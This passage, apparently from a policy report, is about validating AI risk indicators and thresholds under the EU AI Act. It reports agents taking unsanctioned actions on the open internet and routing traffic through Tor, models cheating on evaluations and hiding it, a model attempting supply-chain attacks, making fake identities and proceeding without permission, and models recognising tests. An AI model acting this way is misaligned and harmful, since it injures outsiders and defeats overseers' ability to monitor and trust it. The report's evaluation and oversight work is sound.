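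The incident is also a poor basis for ranking models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Incident counts also depend on monitoring. AISI noticed the problem because its general security system flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it missed. A regulator that compared developers by their reported incidents would tend to penalise those that monitor most closely.

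### What earlier indicators had suggested

Hacking scores had shown that agents might be able to break into real systems, but not that they would do so unasked. Studies of how models behave in tests gave better warnings. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. In April, AISI described an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, that identified the Institute by name despite countermeasures. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make METR's estimate of its time horizon very uncertain.

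On 21 July, after the Hugging Face attack but four days before its own incident began, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Looking for an unintended route to a high score is close to what the agents later did on the open internet.

However, none of these findings gave a probability of an attack on outsiders, and the right warnings are easy to pick out afterwards. The result on cheating also can't separate safer models from riskier ones. If every model cheats, a rule that flags cheaters flags every model, so its miss rate is zero and its false-alarm rate is 100%. Each model's rate of cheating on the same tasks could be more useful. An agency would need to record those rates in advance and see whether models with higher rates go on to cause more incidents.

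The official indicators were less informative. Training compute doesn't indicate whether an agent will stay within its task. Reach, the number of users, would have been close to zero for these models in these configurations, because customers couldn't buy them. AISI concludes that capable agents can also cause harm while they are still in a laboratory or testing programme, before release.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

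A model's propensity is what it tends to do unasked, while its capability is what it can do when someone wants it to. OpenAI makes this distinction in its plans for GPT-6 Astra, whose safeguards have to deal with both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. California's SB 53 also covers both, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes attacks that nobody asked the model to carry out.

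In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers completed such an attack on a target outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

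Because these figures count completed attacks, they mix propensity with capability:

completion rate = share of runs with an attempt × success rate of attempts

Suppose both models attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but Astra's attempts succeed 73% of the time and Sol's succeed 16% of the time. Their completion rates would be about 29% and 6%, although the two models are equally prone to attack. Such a gap is plausible because Astra is much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. An agency needs the share of runs with an attempt to compare propensities, but the completion rate is better for estimating harm.

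A model's propensity to misbehave also varies with the situation, so different tests can give opposite impressions of it. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as far better behaved and left out less flattering independent tests. The system card does describe those tests, in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, created fake identities and sometimes carried on after asking for permission and not receiving it.

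A single success proves that a model has a capability, but its propensity to misbehave is a rate, so the expected number of cases grows with use. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%. A rate at that bound would produce about 3,000 cases in a million similar runs in ordinary use.

### When a model recognises a test

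That bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. This assumption can fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models from 2025, all since superseded, would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in an AI company. They also looked for evaluation awareness. Another model simulated the user and made up the results of commands. They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people reviewed some of these and found that all the ones they reviewed were false alarms.

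To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers collected transcripts of AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, for ordinary work. They summarised each task and ran it again in the simulation. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which one came from a test. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than chance.

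But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. They often noted that the situation was unusually sensitive, and making the simulated user or command line more realistic can't hide that. Souly and colleagues suggest that this matters less if the real job involves the same kind of task, since the model would be just as suspicious there.

They also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable. The simulation could go back and try another approach after a model voiced suspicion, which makes the model seem less suspicious in the final version of a conversation than in the full record.

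Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognised 800 of the 1,000 runs in the earlier example as tests. Only the other 200 runs then provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test doesn't solve this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A mention also doesn't prove that the model acted on its suspicion, and the models in the study often went on to treat the scenario as real.

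Test results can also overstate the harm a model would do outside the test. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may attack it more readily than it otherwise would, though such an attack can still harm real people. AISI still can't say how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional scenario, so the model's behaviour might have been worse than it would be in ordinary work.

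If a developer trains a model on a particular trap and then tests it with a similar one, a good result may show only that the model learned to avoid that kind of trap. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to identify which behavioural tests it had built after training. The revision adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

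### From failure rates to harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face this summer worked over many steps and in large groups. Many published safety benchmarks couldn't have revealed this behaviour. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, while only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. They also found that 68% use single exchanges with one isolated model.

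For misuse of chatbots, where these benchmarks fit better, a failure rate still doesn't show how often failures occur in practice. Yu and colleagues propose weighting it by real demand:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a long-superseded model, using a public collection of real conversations to estimate demand.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
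|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

(The last column follows from the formula. The paper prints about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which its own inputs don't support.)

The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it answers about six times as many sexual requests because people make far more of them. These counts don't measure severity, and one answer that helps someone plan an attack may do more harm than thousands of explicit stories.

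The number of users can also affect potential harm more than differences in test scores do. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for Sol, mostly because the estimate assumes market shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The estimate rests on many rough assumptions and doesn't measure actual injuries, but it shows why a safety score is more useful when combined with a measure of reach.

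### Combining capability and safety tests

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, proposes a "dual-trigger" system for deciding which models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The system would consider both a model's general capabilities and its harmful propensities, as measured by safety benchmarks.

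To limit costs, every model would first take cheap capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. The others would take more demanding tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

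The proposal leaves open whether either trigger would be enough to classify a model or both would be required. The choice matters a great deal. In an invented example, the capability test misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the less mature safety benchmark misses 50% and flags 40%. If their errors are independent, the two rules perform as follows.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
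|---|---|---|
| Capability test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either test is enough | 10% | 46% |
| Both tests are required | 60% | 4% |

For open-weight models, it would be a serious mistake to require both dangerous capabilities and a bad safety score for classification. A capable model could go unclassified because it refuses harmful requests, and someone could then remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A bad safety score can reasonably prompt closer examination, but a model with dangerous capabilities shouldn't be exempt because it scores well on safety.

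If either test is enough to flag a model, the main problem is false alarms. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the prompts in AI Luminate, a widely used safety benchmark, so a strict limit could flag much of the market. Vanschoren also acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the relevant risks, and recommends having expert groups keep them up to date.

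Some of its examples also confuse the two triggers. For loss of control, it cites METR's time horizon, which measures capability but not whether the model will obey its limits. If both triggers were capability tests, they would miss the same models. The agency would need a different kind of test for the second trigger, something like AISI's simulations, with attempts and completed attacks counted separately.

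Even a good propensity test probably wouldn't have changed the classification of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, since their capabilities alone would justify close scrutiny. But it could have affected how people handled them, such as whether testers gave them open internet access. The second trigger would matter more for classifying weaker models with many users, which can cause harm that a capability threshold isn't designed to catch.

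## How regulators and standards bodies can run these checks

The experiments described so far each changed one or two things about a small group of models and used their own tasks and scoring rules, so their results are hard to combine. For example, nobody can tell from them whether fine-tuning makes a given indicator less predictive than a new scaffold does. An agency could find out by testing a fixed group of models, called a reference panel, under every kind of change and retesting it as new techniques appear.

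### Choosing the outcome and the models

The agency should choose the outcome it wants to predict before it picks any models, or it may end up choosing whichever outcome its favourite indicator predicts. If it is concerned about hacking, the outcome could be the share of 100 unpublished hacking tasks that a model solves, with 30% as the threshold for danger.

Suppose an agency can test twelve models. Most should be close to the danger threshold, where errors matter, with two or three far from it to help estimate the slope α. Each should have a different base model, because models that share a base tend to fail together. At least half should be open-weight, so that the agency can fine-tune them on its own. Distillation produces a new model, so the agency can cover it only by including a few distilled students in the panel.

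Every model attempts the tasks under five conditions. In the baseline, the model runs as released, in a simple scaffold with a small token budget. Each of the other four conditions makes one change to the baseline: raising the token budget to 10 million, switching to the best public scaffold, fine-tuning the model to remove refusals, or fine-tuning it on examples of successful hacking.

The indicators are whatever the agency knew at release, such as training compute, a general capability score and the baseline result. The agency can check them all against the same outcomes, so adding one takes almost no extra work. For the baseline result, it should calculate the indicator from half the tasks and the outcome from the other half, so that a lucky choice of tasks doesn't raise both.

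The agency then repeats the fit, leaving out each of the four changes in turn, and measures rank stability, calibration and the miss rate on the change it left out.

People who want to misuse a model will combine these changes, and the combined gain may differ from the sum of the separate gains. A sixth condition that applies all four changes at once would test whether it does.

### Publishing the decision rule first

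An agency should publish its rule for keeping or changing a threshold before it sees the results, because afterwards it can nearly always find a reason to keep the threshold. For example, it could promise to keep the threshold if it misses no dangerous model under any held-out change, and to move it if a single new threshold would catch every dangerous model while flagging no more than two harmless ones. If no threshold can do that, the agency would add another indicator. In the next round, the agency has to test any new threshold on models that have joined the panel since, because it chose that threshold to fit the old ones.

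The rule also has to cover runs that crash or end in cheating, since how crashed runs were handled doubled one of the gaps in Starace's scaffold experiment. A sensible default is to fix the fault and run the task again. If doubtful runs remain, the agency can score the model twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. If both scores fall on the same side of the danger line, the agency doesn't need to resolve the doubtful runs.

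The national institutes' joint exercise, reported by Seah and colleagues, shows how much such definitions affect the results. In its tests for fraud and leaks of private information, an agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it, so the pass rate mixes safety with usefulness. Responses that nobody could assess counted against the pass rate but were left out of the comparison between human and machine judges. The people checking the machine judges could also see the machines' verdicts, which may have biased them towards agreement. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, the engineers formed their own view first, and a panel should do the same.

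### What a panel would cost

Testing twelve models under five conditions, with five runs of each of 100 tasks, would take 30,000 runs. At 10 million tokens per run, they would use at most 300 billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at $1 per million. Actual use would be lower because many runs finish early and the baseline has a smaller budget. The $1 price is hypothetical, and at $10 per million the cost would be $3 million. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens, as in the UK institute's capture-the-flag tests, would multiply either cost by five. Including the sixth condition would add 20%.

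People also have to read some of the transcripts to look for cheating and broken tasks. Reading 5% of them, at 20 minutes each, would take 500 hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. Writing 100 good hacking tasks could easily cost more.

The way an agency divides its runs between tasks and repeats also affects how precise the score is. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, the standard error of a score near 50% is between 2.2 and 5 points. It is near the lower figure if all the tasks are equally hard for the model, and near the higher one if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. With 250 tasks and two runs of each, the token bill is the same but the range is 2.2 to 3.2 points. Using more tasks is therefore better, unless the agency needs repeated runs to measure how consistent a model is.

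Fine-tuning adds noise because versions of a model that differ only in the random seed can behave quite differently. Testing every model with three seeds would add 24,000 runs for the two tuned conditions. Tuning each model five times with different seeds and giving each version one of the five runs is much cheaper. This measures the average behavior of the tuned versions, but it measures any single version less precisely.

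The panel's main weakness is its small number of models. If five of the twelve turn out to be dangerous and the indicator flags all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Getting that bound below 10% takes 29 dangerous models, if the indicator flags them all. An agency that adds two dangerous models every six months would need another six years to reach that number. Six agencies with similar panels and no models in common would already have about 30 combined.

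### Access and confidentiality

The checks need different kinds of access, and some of it only the developer can give.

| Check | Access needed | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger token budgets and new scaffolds | A fixed version of the model, without filters on the provider's servers | The provider, or nobody if the weights are public |
| Removing refusals and specialist tuning | The weights, or a tuning service that adds no safeguards of its own | The provider, or nobody if the weights are public |
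| Distilled students | Records of which model wrote the training data and what base model it came from | The student's developer |
| Training compute | Logs of the training runs, or records of the rented chips | The developer or the cloud company |
| Cheating and recognition of tests | The model's full written reasoning | The provider |

A panel also needs old models to stay available, since it repeats its tests on them. Providers often retire old versions, so an agency should ask them to promise to keep each panel model running for testers, perhaps for three years. The agency also needs some assurance that it is testing the model customers use. Ansari lists lying about a deployed model's identity as one way a company could defeat oversight.

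Developers seem more willing to grant access than they were. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants third-party evaluators, and adds that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier. Who qualifies as an evaluator is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the question held by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

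Outside evaluators usually examine a company's newest and most capable model, but a panel also needs older and smaller ones that everyone assumes are safe. Relying on volunteers could also bias the panel. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta has not. If only willing companies provide models, the miss rate may not apply to the others. Open-weight models can partly fill the gap because they can be included without the developer's agreement.

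The agency should keep secret its current tasks, any working attacks, the weights of closed models and the model versions without refusals. A leaked version tuned to hack could do more harm than a wrong threshold. The agency should also run the tests on a closed network with local copies of the tools agents need, given what agents with open internet access did in the UK institute's tests in July 2026. The joint exercise used simulated tools in its fraud and leakage tests, which made the tests safer but less realistic.

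Whether to name the models is harder to decide. The joint exercise called them A, B, C and D, which protected the companies but prevented outsiders from comparing the results with training compute or later tests. An agency could instead publish each model's forecast and result under a code, with its training compute rounded to the nearest factor of three, and release the names a year later. Some readers will guess the names sooner, but the delay may still persuade companies to take part.

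### When companies aim at the indicator

Once an indicator has legal consequences, companies have a reason to change the reading without changing the risk. They want low readings for compute and dangerous capabilities, and high ones for safety. A company might stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, split a popular model into variants so each has fewer users, or train a model on the published safety prompts.

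Some of these responses are welcome. If a company removes virology papers from its training data to lower its score on a pathogen test, the model may really be less dangerous. It is a problem if the score changes but the outcome doesn't, which a panel can detect because its outcome tasks are unpublished.

For a single model, the agency can compare results on public and hidden versions of the same test. If a model solves 38% of 200 public tasks and 52% of 200 hidden ones, the 14-point gap is suspicious, given a standard error of about 5 points. But the hidden tasks may be easier, so the agency should check whether other models show the same gap.

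Even a clear gap doesn't prove intent. People inside the company may know more, and the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Keeping the whole indicator secret would be simpler, but a company told only that its model exceeded a threshold couldn't find errors in the indicator or contest it. Companies would often have good grounds to contest it, since audits found many faulty tasks in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

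A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the cut-off and some sample tasks, keep the live tasks secret, and release a third of them after each round. With two rounds a year, a task stays secret for up to eighteen months, and the remaining two-thirds provide a basis for comparing one round with the next. If a company appeals, an independent evaluator could examine the disputed tasks under a confidentiality agreement. This compromise doesn't work for compute thresholds because a company has to know the threshold before it trains a model.

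### How often to repeat the checks

A panel could run every six months, the interval that Erben and colleagues and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for reviews. If methods improve 6x a year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 between rounds. At 3x a year, the factor is about 1.7. An agency can allow for this by setting the cut-off at the level it expects to be right halfway to the next round.

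An agency that starts new rounds only on fixed dates would react slowly to a sudden jump in scores. Once a month, it could also run two panel models once through the 100 tasks with the newest public scaffold, which would cost at most $2,000 in tokens at the invented price. This would reliably detect only large jumps, of perhaps 15 points, but those are the most urgent. The agency should also start a new round early if a model scores above every member of the panel, an audit finds many broken tasks, or a model below the threshold causes a serious incident.

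Each benchmark cut-off should also have an expiry date. Benchmarks become less predictive over time, so a cut-off that nobody has checked for a year deserves little trust. The agency could widen its safety margin when a cut-off expires, which would give both it and the companies a reason to finish the next round of checks.

### What EU law already allows

The EU already has most of the powers needed to act on a panel's results. Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the article's thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when these thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it adopts itself. Pinsent Masons describes making these updates as a statutory duty.

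| Panel result | Agency's response | EU power |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous model falls below the threshold | Classify that model individually | Designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel |
| Several do, but another threshold would catch them | Move the threshold | Delegated act amending the threshold |
| No threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones | Add another indicator | Delegated act adding benchmarks or indicators |
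| The threshold flags a harmless model | Take the model out of the class | The provider's own argument that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |

A provider can make that last argument when it reports passing the threshold, which it must do within two weeks. If the Commission designated the model individually, recital 111 of the EU AI Act lets the provider ask for a reassessment.

The Act does not explain how to tell when an update is needed. The recital calls for "strong predictors", but neither it nor Article 51 explains how to check whether an indicator still is one, or how often. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a section on updates, but it covers updates to the guidelines themselves.

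Without such a check, the debate has mostly been about how many companies the threshold should cover. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. If methods improve 6x a year, the training compute needed for a given capability fell more than threefold between the two reports.

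A panel could tell member states roughly how many dangerous models each proposed threshold would miss. They need that figure to choose a threshold, but the panel can't decide how much paperwork is acceptable.

The Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026, but an internal note from February listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis. That would update the threshold without improving the other indicators that the Commission uses for models below it. Mondaq lists no new compute threshold among the main changes made by the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026.

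The scientific panel is the natural body to oversee this work. It has 60 independent experts, and its remit includes model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi among the panel's members. Both led studies for the Joint Research Centre that proposed ways to classify models. Their expertise is useful, but other members should judge whether those proposals work.

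The panel has only just started. Its members discussed the scope of their first work, including evaluations, in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had also contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped containment. Each alert concerns one model, so even an active panel would need a systematic sample to estimate a miss rate.

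Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Its first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August, covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

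These powers help with part of the programme. A request for information can produce training records and past test results, but its purpose is to check whether one company complies with the law. A company could reasonably object to handing over a version of its model without refusals just to help the Commission check its own threshold. The Commission would do better to negotiate that access separately and use its formal powers to verify what companies report.

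Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have already called for such verification in an open letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. A panel would need the same staff and equipment.

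### Shared panels and standards

The American state laws define a frontier model by compute alone, so a panel's results wouldn't affect which models the laws cover unless a legislature acted on them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't set these thresholds, but it tests models and could contribute results to a shared panel.

The joint exercise is the closest precedent for such a panel. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks, and Britain led those on hacking. The other participants included Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission, and several translated tasks or checked results in their own languages. They wanted to improve testing methods, not to rank models or validate an indicator, and the two models tested in each part would have been too few for either. But the division of labour would suit a larger panel, in which each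 institute tests different models on shared tasks and all of them test a few of the same models to check whether their results agree.

The institutes would need written rules to make their results comparable, and standards bodies have experience writing them. The three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, have permanent seats on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on standards and other aspects of the Act. Uuk reports that the forum discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for its advice at its second meeting, in November 2026. No regulator, national institute or standards body seems to have published a procedure for revalidating a risk indicator.

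Standards committees may be too slow to specify these checks in full. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards for them were late. A standard that named particular benchmarks could easily be out of date by the time it was published. Standards should therefore cover what changes slowly: how to hold out a type of change, how to treat crashed runs, and which details of the model, scaffold and token budget a tester must record. Regulators can then choose the tasks and cut-offs and replace them every six months without waiting for a committee.
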